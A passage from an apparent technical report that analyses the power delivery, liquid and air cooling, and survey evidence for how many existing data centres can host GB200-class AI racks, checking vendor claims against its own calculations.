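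Nvidia handles slower changes by controlling the GPUs. A power cap makes the load climb gradually when a job starts. If the job stops suddenly, the GPUs deliberately burn power, then taper off at a rate the grid can follow. Nvidia tested the new power supplies on one power shelf in a GB200 rack while the rack trained a language model, and peak demand from the grid fell by 30%. A reduction that large would let an operator plan a building closer to the average load, though this was the manufacturer's own test on a single shelf.

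The best evidence at full scale comes from Meta. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that fills the dips in power draw with pointless calculations. Meta first considered running it only when a dip was coming, but that would have required extensive changes to PyTorch, the framework that runs the training jobs, and the site's power monitoring was too slow to trigger it. So the engineers ran it continuously alongside the training job. The program works only on data in the GPU's registers, so it doesn't compete for memory. It also times its own instructions and backs off if they slow down, because a delay suggests that the training job needs the same circuits.

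The program can generate a load of nearly 800 W on each GB200 GPU, and it slowed training by less than 3%. In a run on a cluster that spanned Meta's region, it completely removed the pulses from training. However, it wastes energy. If all 83,000 GPUs at the site ran the program at 800 W during a gap, they would draw about 66 MW, and the cooling system would have to remove the heat.

Batteries avoid most of that waste. *EasyRider* is a rack-level design that uses a passive filter for fast changes in power and a battery for slow ones, which spreads a drop in the power drawn from the grid over thirty seconds or more. It needs no changes to the training software, and Jensen and colleagues have tested a 10 kW prototype. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for a prototype of this size at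 $3,500. At the same price per kilowatt, parts for a 132 kW rack would cost about $46,000, although the cost is unlikely to scale exactly in proportion from a laboratory prototype.

Nvidia recommends large batteries at the grid connection to handle changes in power draw that last seconds to minutes, such as those at the start and end of whole jobs. Jensen and colleagues, who are promoting a competing design, point out that a battery there doesn't protect the building's internal wiring from the swings, because that wiring runs between the battery and the racks.

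For an older hall, power swings look like a smaller obstacle than the wiring because the fixes don't require work on the building. The capacitors come inside the rack's power shelves, and Meta's engineers can switch on their program with a single software setting.

### Where 50 volts runs out

Racks now use up to 54 V. At that voltage, a 1 MW rack would need about 18,500 A. Nvidia estimates that the rack's bus bar could take up to 200 kg of copper and that its power shelves would fill up to 64 units of rack height. HPE's rack for a related GB200 system has only 48 units, so 64 units of power shelves wouldn't fit in it.

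The exact limit is unclear. In 2025 Nvidia said that low-voltage distribution begins to run into physical limits above 200 kW. Huntington and Tu now put the power system for Vera Rubin racks at up to 330 kW, and expect liquid-cooled shelves and bus bars to support 570 kW in one rack position. Nvidia can evidently use low-voltage distribution at higher power than it first suggested, but each increase requires more copper, more cooling and more space that could otherwise hold GPUs.

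For the same power, a rack draws a sixteenth as much current at 800 V DC as at 50 V, so a 600 kW rack would need 750 A instead of 12,000 A. Converters in the rack would still have to step the voltage down for the chips, but the high current would travel a much shorter distance.

The gain over the 415 V AC that buildings already use is much smaller. Nvidia claims that 800 V DC carries 85% more power through the same conductor size and needs 45% less copper. The higher voltage accounts for most of the extra power. Each of the three conductors in a 415 V supply delivers about 240 W per ampere, and each of the two in an 800 V DC supply delivers 400 W, or 67% more. The rest presumably comes from losses that occur only with alternating current, which Nvidia also mentions. So 800 V solves a severe problem inside the rack, but in the rest of the building it mainly improves efficiency. Huntington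 and Tu state that it should complement existing AC systems, not replace them.

Direct current is also harder to switch off safely, because if a connection fails, the resulting arc can keep burning. Alternating current passes through zero many times a second, which helps to extinguish an arc. Huntington and Tu therefore plan to use connectors that cut the power before anyone can unplug them, and breakers that act faster than ordinary mechanical ones. They are still comparing four ways of grounding the system, and the industry has not yet settled parts of the certification.

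New sites can use blocks of about 4.8 MW that supply 800 V DC to a whole data hall. For a cluster of racks in an existing building, Huntington and Tu describe a power centre of up to 2 MW at the end of a row, which leaves the upstream electrical rooms unchanged. They expect it in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

The nearest option is a "power rack", a cabinet that stands beside the compute racks, takes in ordinary AC and supplies them with 800 V DC. According to Huntington and Tu, production starts in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* presents it as a way to use existing facilities without changing the building's electrical system, but the white paper warns that the row's AC capacity may need checking and that the cabinet takes up floor space. The power rack also needs 415 to 480 V, so a 208 V hall can't feed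 it directly.

The power rack converts electricity but doesn't add to the hall's supply. One power rack supports about 660 kW, which it draws through at least twelve 100 A cables. In a hall that supplies 5 kW per rack, that is as much power as 132 rack positions receive.

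## Removing the heat

The cooling system has to carry heat away from a GB200-class rack as fast as the chips produce it. The same equation applies to air and to water:

heat per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by 1 °C, about 1.0 kilojoule for air and 4.2 for water. Engineers use it, with the heat load and a chosen temperature rise, to calculate how much air or water must pass through the rack.

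### Air against water

If air removed all of the 132 kW that HPE gives for the rack and warmed by 15 °C on the way through, the rack would need 132 ÷ (1.005 × 15), or 8.8 kg of air per second. That is 7.3 cubic metres per second, at about 1.2 kg per cubic metre. The air would average 5.3 metres per second across the entire front of a cabinet the size of Lenovo's GB300 (0.6 m wide and just under 2.3 m high), and would move faster between the components. With the same temperature rise, a 5 kW rack needs 0.28 cubic metres per second, which crosses the same area at 0.2 metres per second.

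Water cooling needs far less volume than air cooling, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same temperature rise. Removing the 115 kW that HPE assigns to liquid, with a 10 °C rise, takes 115 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or 2.75 kg of water per second. That is about 165 litres per minute, which would flow through a pipe 5 cm across at roughly walking pace.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

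The liquid absorbs heat in cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and have narrow channels inside. The chips heat a plate unevenly because each of the two GPUs in a superchip can draw four times as much power as the CPU beside them. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (Liu, 2026) simulated one plate over all three chips, with coolant at 25 °C. Plain parallel channels gave an average temperature of 32 °C, but the hottest point reached 72 °C. The peak fell to 36 °C with a branching pattern that a program had shaped around the hot areas.

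Liu's model is linear, so coolant at 45 °C would raise all these temperatures by 20 °C, and the plain plate would peak at 92 °C. The simulation is two-dimensional, and the plain plate may be a weak baseline because its narrow inlet left many channels short of coolant. Still, the simulation suggests that the plate's design largely determines how warm the coolant can be.

Hoses run from the cold plates to quick disconnects at the back of each tray, which let a technician remove the tray without draining the rack. The quick disconnects plug into two manifolds, vertical pipes at the rear of the cabinet, one for supply and one for return. The manifolds connect to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, the racks' coolant passes its heat through metal walls to the building's water without the two liquids mixing.

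This separation lets the building use ordinary treated water while the cold plates get a much cleaner coolant. It also leaves the coolant a few degrees warmer than the building water, about 5 °C in Lenovo's standard designs. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, advises designers to keep the coolant above the room's dew point, because moisture from the air condenses on colder pipes.

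A CDU can serve one rack or many. Lenovo says units inside the rack go up to about 100 kW, which is slightly too little for a GB200 NVL72. However, HPE now offers rack-mounted cooling validated for this machine. One of Lenovo's larger designs connects sixteen racks, each with 77 kW of liquid-cooled load, to a single CDU. Where a building has no suitable water loop, a liquid-to-air unit can release the heat into the room. QCT (2025) describes one large enough for a whole GB200 rack.

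The building water then carries the heat outside, where the owner can get rid of it in three ways:

- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It uses no water, but it can't cool the loop below the outdoor temperature.
- A cooling tower evaporates some water, which cools the rest further than a dry cooler could.
- A chiller is a refrigeration machine. It can supply cold water in any weather but uses the most electricity.

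Many sites combine them. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025) is a design for 3,456 GPUs in one room. It uses liquid-to-liquid CDUs and outdoor coolers with "adiabatic assist", in which evaporating water cools the incoming air on hot days. The chilled water in the title presumably removes the heat that still goes into the room.

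### Temperature, flow and pressure

Lenovo's guide to the GB300 NVL72 lists how much coolant the rack needs at each supply temperature. The last column below is calculated from the rack's 135 kW design load, 90% of which goes to liquid.

| Coolant supply | Flow needed | Pressure drop across the rack | Temperature rise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 litres/min | 2.3 psi | about 30 °C |
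| 30 °C | 71 litres/min | 3.2 psi | about 25 °C |
| 35 °C | 89 litres/min | 4.9 psi | about 20 °C |
| 40 °C | 119 litres/min | 8.5 psi | about 15 °C |
| 45 °C | 177 litres/min | 18.4 psi | about 10 °C |

In every row, the coolant leaves the rack at about 55 °C. Lenovo seems to have fixed this outlet temperature and calculated the flow rate from it. Warmer supply coolant absorbs less heat per litre before reaching 55 °C, so the rack needs a higher flow rate. Not all Blackwell machines share this limit, as the flow rates in Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for trays built on the smaller GB200 NVL4 boards fit a fixed outlet temperature near 75 °C.

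Using coolant at 45 °C instead of 25 °C triples the flow and increases the pressure drop eightfold, so pushing the coolant through the rack takes about 24 times the power. That is still only about 370 W, before losses in the pump and pipes. The main drawback of warm coolant is that the building needs larger pipes, pumps and CDUs, which matters most to an owner who wants to reuse an existing loop.

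### Dirty coolant and leaks

The channels in a cold plate are narrow enough to clog, so the coolant has to stay clean for years. Lenovo requires a 50-micron filter, fewer than 100 bacterial colonies per millilitre, and chemicals that inhibit corrosion and biological growth. It also requires tests for bacteria and corrosion inhibitor every three months. Lenovo considers poor coolant maintenance the largest contributor to failures in liquid-cooled systems.

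The liquid is usually either purified water or PG25, a mixture of water and 25% propylene glycol. Lenovo prefers water because it carries heat better and flows more easily. However, most direct-to-chip systems are designed for PG25, according to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, an article about a May 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE, the American society that writes much of the industry's cooling guidance. An operator can't simply top up one liquid with another, because a different mixture changes the viscosity and heat capacity, and the pumps and heat exchangers then no longer work as designed.

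Corrosion damages the cooling loop gradually. Lenovo bans aluminium from the loop because copper dissolved in the coolant corrodes it. In copper tubes, pitting corrosion makes small holes through the wall, typically after about two years. Welding damages the protective film on stainless steel, and according to the ASHRAE bulletin, a single welded part that isn't properly treated afterwards can endanger the whole system. Iron from that part travels through the coolant and collects in the cold plates.

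Trapped air can also appear late, because it leaves the coolant most readily at high temperatures, which the loop may reach only under heavy load. A system can pass its acceptance tests and develop problems weeks later. An owner who adds a first liquid loop to an old hall therefore takes on maintenance that the hall's staff may never have done. In *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, Davis and Bizo (2023) still expected direct liquid cooling to make its first significant move beyond specialised technical computing.

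A leak is dangerous because the coolant runs close to live electronics and a bus bar that carries more than 2,000 A. Sensors detect drips and pressure changes, and the cooling system may shut down to protect the equipment, depending on the leak's location and severity, according to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026). A leak can therefore stop a rack even if no coolant touches a chip, because the chips lose their cooling. In most other failures, spare pumps or whole spare units take over.

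### When the flow stops

An air-cooled room warms slowly if its cooling fails, because the air, the metal and the building all absorb heat. A call for research from ASHRAE gives time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. In tests of liquid-cooled servers, fully loaded processors slowed down to avoid overheating about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, an experimental study, found that a cooling failure could shut down a data centre in less than a minute.

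The 30-second figure is probably too generous for a GB200. ASHRAE notes that the tests used servers with a design power of at most 160 W, and a single Blackwell GPU can draw more than seven times that. If a GPU's cold plate contains half a kilogram of copper and 50 millilitres of water, warming it by 1 °C takes about 400 joules. With no flow, 1,200 W would heat it by roughly 3 °C per second, using up 30 °C of headroom in about ten seconds. Real plates will differ, but Schneider Electric also describes the available time in seconds.

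How quickly the chips heat up after a cooling failure depends on which part has failed. If the pumps stop, each chip has only the coolant in its own cold plate to absorb its heat. If the pumps keep running but the chiller stops, the whole loop absorbs the heat. With 200 litres of coolant per rack, 115 kW would take about 73 seconds to raise the coolant's temperature by 10 °C. ASME's *Designing for AI Workloads* describes loops with extra volume for this purpose, sometimes in a small storage tank. The pumps need an uninterruptible power supply, as the computers do, because the chips can't go without coolant flow while a generator starts.

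In 2024, ASHRAE recommended backup cooling that is already running when the main system fails, according to the trade outlet DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. It also advised operators to have a plan for moving work elsewhere before the servers begin to slow down.

These precautions seem to have worked so far. According to DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, NTT Global Data Centers has nearly 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity and reports no major failures. This is NTT's own account, and it doesn't show how much of that capacity runs at the density of a GB200 rack. NTT's product chief says steady flow matters more in a liquid system than spare equipment does in an air-based one.

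### The heat that still goes to the room

Liquid cooling removes most of the heat, but 17 kW of the 132 kW from HPE's rack goes into the room's air. That is more than the whole load of a typical older rack. The share is somewhat lower for the GB300 version, at about 10%, or 13.5 kW, according to Lenovo.

Meta's parts list shows where this heat comes from. In it, Ardestani and colleagues mark the GPUs, CPUs, NVLink switches and the network cards for traffic between racks as liquid-cooled. Air cools the drives, the other network cards, the control electronics and some of the voltage converters. The liquid-cooled parts with published power values account for 85% of the rack's total power, and the liquid-cooled network cards add a little more, so Meta's design has about the same split between liquid and air cooling as the others.

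Removing 17 kW of heat with a 15 °C rise in air temperature takes 0.94 cubic metres of air per second, more than three times as much as a 5 kW rack needs. A hall with 1 MW of air cooling could remove this much heat from each of more than fifty GB200 racks. The difficulty is getting enough cool air to one position. An operator can leave neighbouring positions empty or fit a rear-door heat exchanger, a water-cooled coil on the back of the cabinet that cools the exhaust air before it reaches the room.

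In one Lenovo design for racks of H200 GPUs (a later version of the H100), such a door removes 26 kW from each rack and needs 50 litres of water per minute at 17 °C. The cold plates in the same racks run on 45 °C water, so the building has to supply two water loops at different temperatures. In most places, the colder loop will need a chiller for much of the year.

The air-cooled parts also limit where the rack can run. Lenovo allows room air of 10 to 35 °C, but lowers the maximum by 1 °C for every 300 m of altitude, because thin air carries less heat. It rates the GB300 rack only up to 1,524 m above sea level, slightly lower than Denver.

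### Where air cooling ends

Published limits for air cooling range from 10 kW to about 100 kW per rack. They differ mainly because of different assumptions about the room, fans and servers. The table shows the practical effects of several of these loads, assuming a 15 °C rise in air temperature and a GB300-sized cabinet.

| Heat removed by air | Airflow | Average speed across the front |
|---|---|---|
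| 5 kW | 0.28 m³/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 17 kW | 0.94 m³/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 35 kW | 1.9 m³/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 56 kW | 3.1 m³/s | 2.3 m/s |
| 100 kW | 5.5 m³/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 132 kW | 7.3 m³/s | 5.3 m/s |

ASME puts the cooling limit of traditional halls at 10 to 20 kW. Some of the cool air in these halls leaks away before it reaches a server, so sealing the aisles raises the limit.

*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 35 kW per rack, because of airflow and fan power. This is reasonable as a rule about cost, but it can't be a physical limit, since Nvidia's reference rack of air-cooled DGX B300 servers draws about 56 kW.

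Fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so going from 35 to 132 kW with the same fans and cabinet takes 3.8 times the air and more than 50 times the fan power. Lenovo says fans use 20 to 30% of system power in air-cooled machines. At 20%, the fans in a 132 kW rack would use 26 kW, as much as 22 GPUs. Lenovo's figure may be somewhat high, though, since in the same document it claims an energy saving of only 7 to 10% from direct water cooling.

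A rear-door heat exchanger avoids the room's cooling limits by transferring the heat to water at the back of the rack. The fans still have to push all the air through the servers, and now through the coil as well.

Figures near 100 kW usually include some liquid cooling at the chip, so they don't show what air can handle alone. Lenovo's basic cooling tier, for instance, covers racks of 30 to 100 kW, but cold plates remove up to 60% of the heat. At 100 kW, that leaves at least 40 kW for the air, which is close to the 35 kW limit.

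Whether air can cool a group of GPUs depends more on the power in a given volume than on the power of each chip. The DGX B300 cools GPUs of the same generation as the GB300's with air, because an eight-GPU server has room for large heat sinks. A GB300 compute tray holds four GPUs in a space less than 44 mm high. The DGX B300 is therefore a counterexample to another common explanation for liquid cooling, that the chips themselves have become too hot for air. Richard Whitmore, who runs Schneider Electric's cooling business Motivair and so has cooling systems to sell, gives this explanation when he says that liquid became mandatory "once the watts per chip crossed a certain level".

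ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021) predicted that rising power would lead to fewer servers per rack. That is still a sensible way to keep using air cooling, but it doesn't work for the GB200 NVL72, because its copper links require all 72 GPUs to be in the same rack. Published limits for air cooling differ, but all are below the rack's 132 kW, so it can't be cooled by air alone.

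### Warm water and the fully liquid rack

Nvidia says its Rubin generation is the first with 100% liquid cooling and no fans. Parker (2026) reports in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that coolant can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. Lenovo's table lists the same two temperatures for the GB300, so warm coolant predates Rubin. With Rubin, no heat has to leave the rack through the air any more, so the compute racks don't need a second, colder water loop. Storage servers and other ordinary equipment in the same hall may still need cool air.

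Coolant flow has to increase with rack power. At 227 kW and a 10 °C rise in coolant temperature, a Vera Rubin NVL72 needs about 325 litres per minute, nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack at the same supply temperature. A loop sized for GB300 racks could therefore serve only about half as many Vera Rubin racks.

Warm coolant reduces the need for refrigeration because heat flows unaided from hot water to cooler air. If a dry cooler can bring water to within 8 °C of the outdoor temperature, and the CDU supplies coolant 5 °C warmer than that water, coolant at 45 °C needs no refrigeration until it is 32 °C outside. Coolant at 25 °C would need it above 12 °C. These margins are illustrative, but they show why a data centre whose coolant is 20 °C warmer may need its chillers only on hot afternoons rather than routinely.

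Whether a site needs chillers still depends on its climate. Parker contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, where summer afternoons often exceed 40 °C and a dry cooler alone is not enough. Nvidia's cooling director, whom Parker quotes, expects chillers to run for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. Even for those 88 hours or so, the owner has to buy a chiller and reserve electricity for it.

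Those hours tend to come when power is already tight. In Meta's GB200 data centre, which has no building-wide liquid cooling, Ardestani and colleagues planned 300 kW of each 3 MW switchboard's capacity for cooling and other mechanical equipment. In summer 2025, the actual draw exceeded this for short periods. Cooling that needs less power on the hottest day leaves more for GPUs all year, which may be worth more to an AI company than a lower electricity bill.

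Nvidia also claims large savings in water and money:

- Parker says that a conventional site with cooling towers uses about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt each year, and that dry coolers can bring this close to zero in favourable climates. The starting figure is plausible. Removing 1 MW of heat for a year purely by evaporation would take roughly 3.5 million gallons, and a tower also loses some heat directly to the air.
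- A 50 MW facility can save over $4 million a year in energy and water by moving to liquid cooling, according to the same article. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $4 million pays for 50 gigawatt-hours, or 11% of what 50 MW of computers use in a year. An inefficient hall could save that much, but one with a PUE of 1.1 couldn't, because its whole overhead is only 10%.

Both are the manufacturer's estimates for a suitable site, and Parker's article gives no measurements from a working one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling* reports Nvidia's similar claim of a 300-fold improvement for Blackwell and attributes it to the closed loop, in which coolant doesn't evaporate. But that explanation covers only the loop between the racks and the CDU. If the building sends its heat to a cooling tower, water still evaporates there.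 The saving comes from replacing the tower with dry coolers, which warm coolant makes possible in more places.

Warm coolant also reduces the tolerance for disruption, as Honeywell Aerospace's *Why AI infrastructure is forcing a rethink of thermal resiliency* warns. Honeywell has a commercial interest in the subject, but the physics is straightforward. At the 3 °C per second estimated earlier, starting 20 °C warmer shortens the time between a pump failure and overheating by about seven seconds.

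## How many existing data centres meet the thresholds

Existing data halls differ mostly in what each rack position can support. A position can host a GB200-class rack without building work only if it meets five requirements, and industry surveys cover at most two of them.

### Five requirements for one position

The table compares what a GB200 NVL72 rack needs, based on HPE's design figure of 132 kW, with what a rack position provides in a hall designed for 5 kW racks.

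| Requirement | GB200 NVL72 | Position in a 5 kW hall |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the position | 132 kW at 346 to 480 V, with a margin for losing a feed | About 5 kW, in North America often at 208 V |
| Cooling for the liquid | A water loop that removes 115 kW, or a liquid-to-air unit | Usually no loop |
| Air cooling for the remainder | 17 kW | About 5 kW |
| Floor strength | About 1.4 tonnes on one cabinet's footprint | Depends on the building |
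| Space | Room for CDUs, pipes and valves | Depends on the layout |

The power requirement is the strictest because operators have to install any circuits they lack, whereas they can cool the rack's liquid with room air if they have no water loop.

Any count depends heavily on whether it includes halls that use the liquid-to-air substitute. Kao (2026), in *Nvidia Corp's GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year*, quotes an analyst at the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce who expected liquid-to-air systems to dominate AI deployments in 2026, with full liquid-to-liquid cooling becoming more prominent in 2027. If she is right, many operators are installing liquid-cooled racks in halls that have no suitable water loop, and a count of halls with a loop would miss those halls. With the substitute, however, the room's air has to remove all 132 kW, so the third requirement in the table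 grows almost eightfold.

Few operators can do without air cooling. In a late-2025 survey of 985 IT decision-makers by 451 Research, 90% of those with direct-to-chip cooling still combined it with air cooling (Liu, 2026, *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands*).

A floor that can carry the average load of its racks can still be too weak at a particular tile. A 1.4-tonne cabinet 0.6 m wide and 1.2 m deep puts about 1.9 tonnes on each square metre beneath it, or perhaps half that if the aisles are included in the average. If the cabinet stands on four feet, each foot carries about 350 kg, and where two cabinets stand side by side, one raised-floor tile may have to bear a foot from each. Ramps and lifts between the loading dock and the rack's position need checking too.

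### A 3 MW hall with 22 racks

A 3 MW hall laid out for 600 racks of 5 kW could power only 22 GB200 racks at 132 kW each, even if they replaced all the existing racks. They would fill less than 4% of the rack positions.

A working cluster also needs power for support equipment. Nvidia allows 1.2 MW for eight racks and their support equipment, or 150 kW per rack, which lowers the number of compute racks from 22 to 20, with 1,440 GPUs. If every compute rack has one support rack, as in Vertiv's design, the cluster takes up 40 of the 600 positions.

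The share of rack positions that stay in use is the hall's design density per rack divided by 132 kW. It is 8% for a hall built for 10 kW racks and 23% for one built for 30 kW racks. A hall would have to be built for 66 kW racks to keep half its positions in use.

The empty floor leaves plenty of space for CDUs, although pipes may still be hard to route past the existing cables and ducts. With a water loop, the 22 racks release only 374 kW into the air, an eighth of what the hall's air cooling was built to remove. However, the owner loses the value of the unused space, since a company building for these racks from scratch could put 3 MW in a much smaller hall.

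A 3 MW hall is larger than many entire sites. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 40% of respondents put the total IT capacity of their data centre below 3 MW. No site in that group could power 23 GB200 racks, even if its owner rewired every position and removed all other computers. Another 24% reported 30 MW or more, twice the share in 2023. At 150 kW per rack, 30 MW would support 200 GB200 racks, though other equipment already uses much of that power. It is therefore no longer unusual for a site to have enough total capacity for a fairly large cluster.

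### What operators have installed

The best public evidence on individual racks comes from the same survey, which the Uptime Institute ran online in spring 2026. It drew 1,635 responses from people in the industry, but the figures here cover only the 801 who own or operate data centres. Each described the data centre they work in or know best. Just over half work for companies that run data centres for their own use, 21% for colocation providers (which rent space to other companies) and 6% for cloud or hosting firms. Of the 801, 679 answered the question on the most common rack density at their site and 676 answered the one on the highest.

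| Power per rack | Sites where this is the usual rack | Sites where this is the densest rack |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kW | 69% | 25% |
| 10 to 19 kW | 20% | 36% |
| 20 to 49 kW | 8% | 26% |
| 50 kW or more | 3% | 13% |

The usual rack draws even less power than the top row suggests. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 to 5 kW as the most common answer, at 28% of sites, and says that data centres have centred on this range for more than a decade. The colocation company Equinix's own account, *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz, 2026), similarly says that data centres were built for 5 to 10 kW per rack until a few years ago.

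At 76% of sites, no rack reaches 30 kW, the Uptime Institute's lower limit for high density. Only 13% have a rack of 50 kW or more, up from 10% in 2025. That increase could be chance, because random samples of this size could differ by up to about 3.4 percentage points between years with no real change. The share of sites with a rack of 30 kW or more rose from 19% to 24%, which is slightly more than chance alone would be likely to produce. But the respondents chose to take part, so this test is only a rough guide.

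Sites with racks as dense as a GB200 are a subset of the 13%. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) reported in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* that cabinets above 100 kW were still rare among respondents, and inferred that supercomputing and AI training were concentrated in relatively few sites. The 2026 report places most of the year's growth in the band from 50 kW upwards. It also mentions racks above 100 kW, but doesn't give a separate share for them.

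### From installed racks to capable halls

The Uptime Institute asked operators which racks they had installed, so its survey doesn't show that at least 87% of data centres are unable to host a GB200 rack. A hall with high-capacity circuits and a water loop but no customer for them yet would appear in the table as an ordinary hall.

Every site has some unused capacity of this kind, but older halls usually have little. A 5 kW rack, for example, may be on a 30 A circuit, a common size, which can deliver 8.6 kW. The operator could add a few servers there, but the circuit would still supply less than a tenth of the power a GB200 rack needs. Only recent halls that were built for dense racks and are not yet full could be ready without this appearing in the survey.

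Quite a few existing data centres may meet the thresholds. In the 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said that their data centre had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past twelve months: 23% had built new space, 17% had upgraded existing space and 12% had done both. For the next twelve months, 70% planned to build or upgrade such space. At first sight, these figures contradict the idea that dense halls are scarce.

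Much of the apparent conflict disappears if "high density" means something well below 120 kW. Only 24% of sites have a rack of 30 kW or more, so at least 28 of the 52 percentage points must come from sites with no such rack, assuming that the people who answered the two questions are broadly the same. More than half of these projects have therefore either produced space that is still empty or raised the density to a level below 30 kW. Two other answers make modest upgrades the likelier explanation for most of them:

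- Asked what drives their densest racks, 59% of respondents named ordinary business software such as databases. Only 21% named training generative AI models.
- In a separate survey in 2025, most operators said that liquid cooling becomes necessary somewhere above 20 kW per rack, so a 25 kW rack would already seem dense to many of them.

Still, 29% of sites upgraded existing space within a single year, so owners evidently rebuild older halls, even if few aim for 120 kW.

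The 50 kW threshold causes errors in both directions. A single 56 kW rack of air-cooled DGX B300 servers puts a site in the top band even if it has no liquid cooling. A site full of Meta's half-size GB200 racks, at 49.2 kW each, could fall below that band.

The percentages also give every site the same weight, whatever its size. In a group of 100 sites with the survey's mix of capacities, the 40 smallest would have less than 120 MW in total, while the 24 largest would have at least 720 MW. If dense racks are mainly at large sites, much more than 13% of the industry's power can feed them. The number of sites is the better guide for someone renting space for one rack, but the megawatts matter more for frontier-scale training.

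The survey may also underrepresent very large AI sites, because a campus with a thousand GB200 racks contributes at most a few answers, and a small corporate server hall can contribute as many. Donnellan and colleagues describe dedicated AI facilities as growing in number but still few compared with conventional data centres.

### Direct counts of liquid cooling

The number of halls with liquid cooling would better indicate how many data centres meet the thresholds than the number of installed racks would. In Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), 22% of 512 respondents said their organisation used direct liquid cooling in its data centres, and 75% said it used ordinary room air conditioning. Respondents could choose more than one type of cooling.

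The 22% is too high as an estimate of halls ready for a GB200. A bank with thirty halls counts as a user even if it has only one liquid-cooled rack. The category also includes immersion cooling, which submerges whole servers in fluid and can't be used for a GB200 rack. A loop built for a small supercomputer may have far too little flow for 115 kW per rack. On the other hand, the figure predates many GB300 shipments, and it leaves out organisations that would use liquid-to-air units but hadn't bought them yet. Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026) repeats the survey with 1,034 respondents and gives subscribers a breakdown by region and data-centre size.

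The respondents also gave reasons why the number grows slowly. Ease of fitting a system into existing infrastructure was the factor they most often considered decisive (46%). The most common barriers were a lack of standards (39%) and cost (38%).

Other surveys give much higher figures, and the highest are hard to believe. In the 451 Research survey, 63% of respondents said that their data centres already supported AI applications. A single server with one GPU could count, so this is weak evidence that they can host dense racks. Of the operators with AI workloads, 49% reported two-phase immersion, in which the fluid boils on the chips. If these operators are the same 63%, about 31% of all respondents use this one method, more than the 22% of organisations in the Uptime Institute's survey that use direct liquid cooling of any kind. The few months between the two surveys can't explain the gap.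 More likely, many respondents counted pilot projects or misunderstood the categories. IT decision-makers may also know less about a building's cooling than the people who run it. The Uptime Institute's figure deserves more weight.

The figure from AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, falls in between. *The Data Center Density Dilemma* (Kleyman, 2026) says AFCOM's report for 2026 found that 36% of respondents had implemented liquid cooling and another 28% planned to within two years. But AFCOM counts rear-door heat exchangers as liquid cooling, although they supply no liquid to cold plates, and they were one of the two methods respondents named most often. A hall that has them does at least have water pipes near its racks, which makes cold-plate cooling easier to add.

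### Why AFCOM's average is so much higher

AFCOM's survey also seems to show far denser racks than the Uptime Institute's. Kleyman reports an AFCOM average of 27 kW per rack in 2026, up from 16 kW a year earlier and 6.1 kW in the report's first edition. Donnellan and colleagues put the average in Uptime's 2026 survey at just over 11 kW, up from 9 kW.

The Uptime Institute asks for the most common density at each site and averages the answers, whereas AFCOM reports an average rack density, which a few very dense racks can raise substantially. A hall with ninety racks of 5 kW and ten GB200 racks of 132 kW has an average density of 17.7 kW, but its most common density is still 5 kW. If AFCOM's respondents reported true averages for their halls, a modest number of AI racks would explain part of the gap between the two organisations' figures.

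A few dense sites raise the Uptime Institute's average too. Without the 6% of sites where the usual rack draws 30 kW or more, the average falls from 11 to 7.8 kW, so those sites must average roughly 60 kW. For the overall average to reach AFCOM's 27 kW, such sites would have to make up more than a third of the sample. A few extreme answers therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two surveys. AFCOM must also have reached different data centres or received answers to a different question.

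AFCOM's respondents may run larger sites. In 2025 they reported a mean facility size of 32 MW, according to a release on Business Wire. In the Uptime Institute's survey that year, 43% of sites were below 3 MW, although a few huge campuses could give that sample a similar mean. Recruitment may also explain the difference. AFCOM's parent company, Informa Connect, invited people online to take a survey of five to ten minutes and offered gift cards to the first hundred. An open invitation can attract a different group each year, and people with new AI projects may be keener to answer. The Uptime Institute's survey is also voluntary, but several hundred people answer each question, and the results change only gradually from year to year.

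The jump from 16 to 27 kW is itself a reason for doubt. Even if every data centre in AFCOM's survey replaced a third of its racks in a year, which is a fast rate, the new racks would have to average 49 kW to bring the overall average to 27 kW. Yet three quarters of the Uptime Institute's sites have no racks of 30 kW or more. A change in who answered the survey, or a few sites with very dense new halls, explains the jump better than a general replacement of racks. However, in *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026), a blog post for Upsite, which sells airflow products, Drew Robb describes AFCOM's members as traditional data centres and takes the rise as a sign that they have now joined the shift to AI. If he is right about the membership, the 27 kW average is even harder to reconcile with the Uptime Institute's figures.

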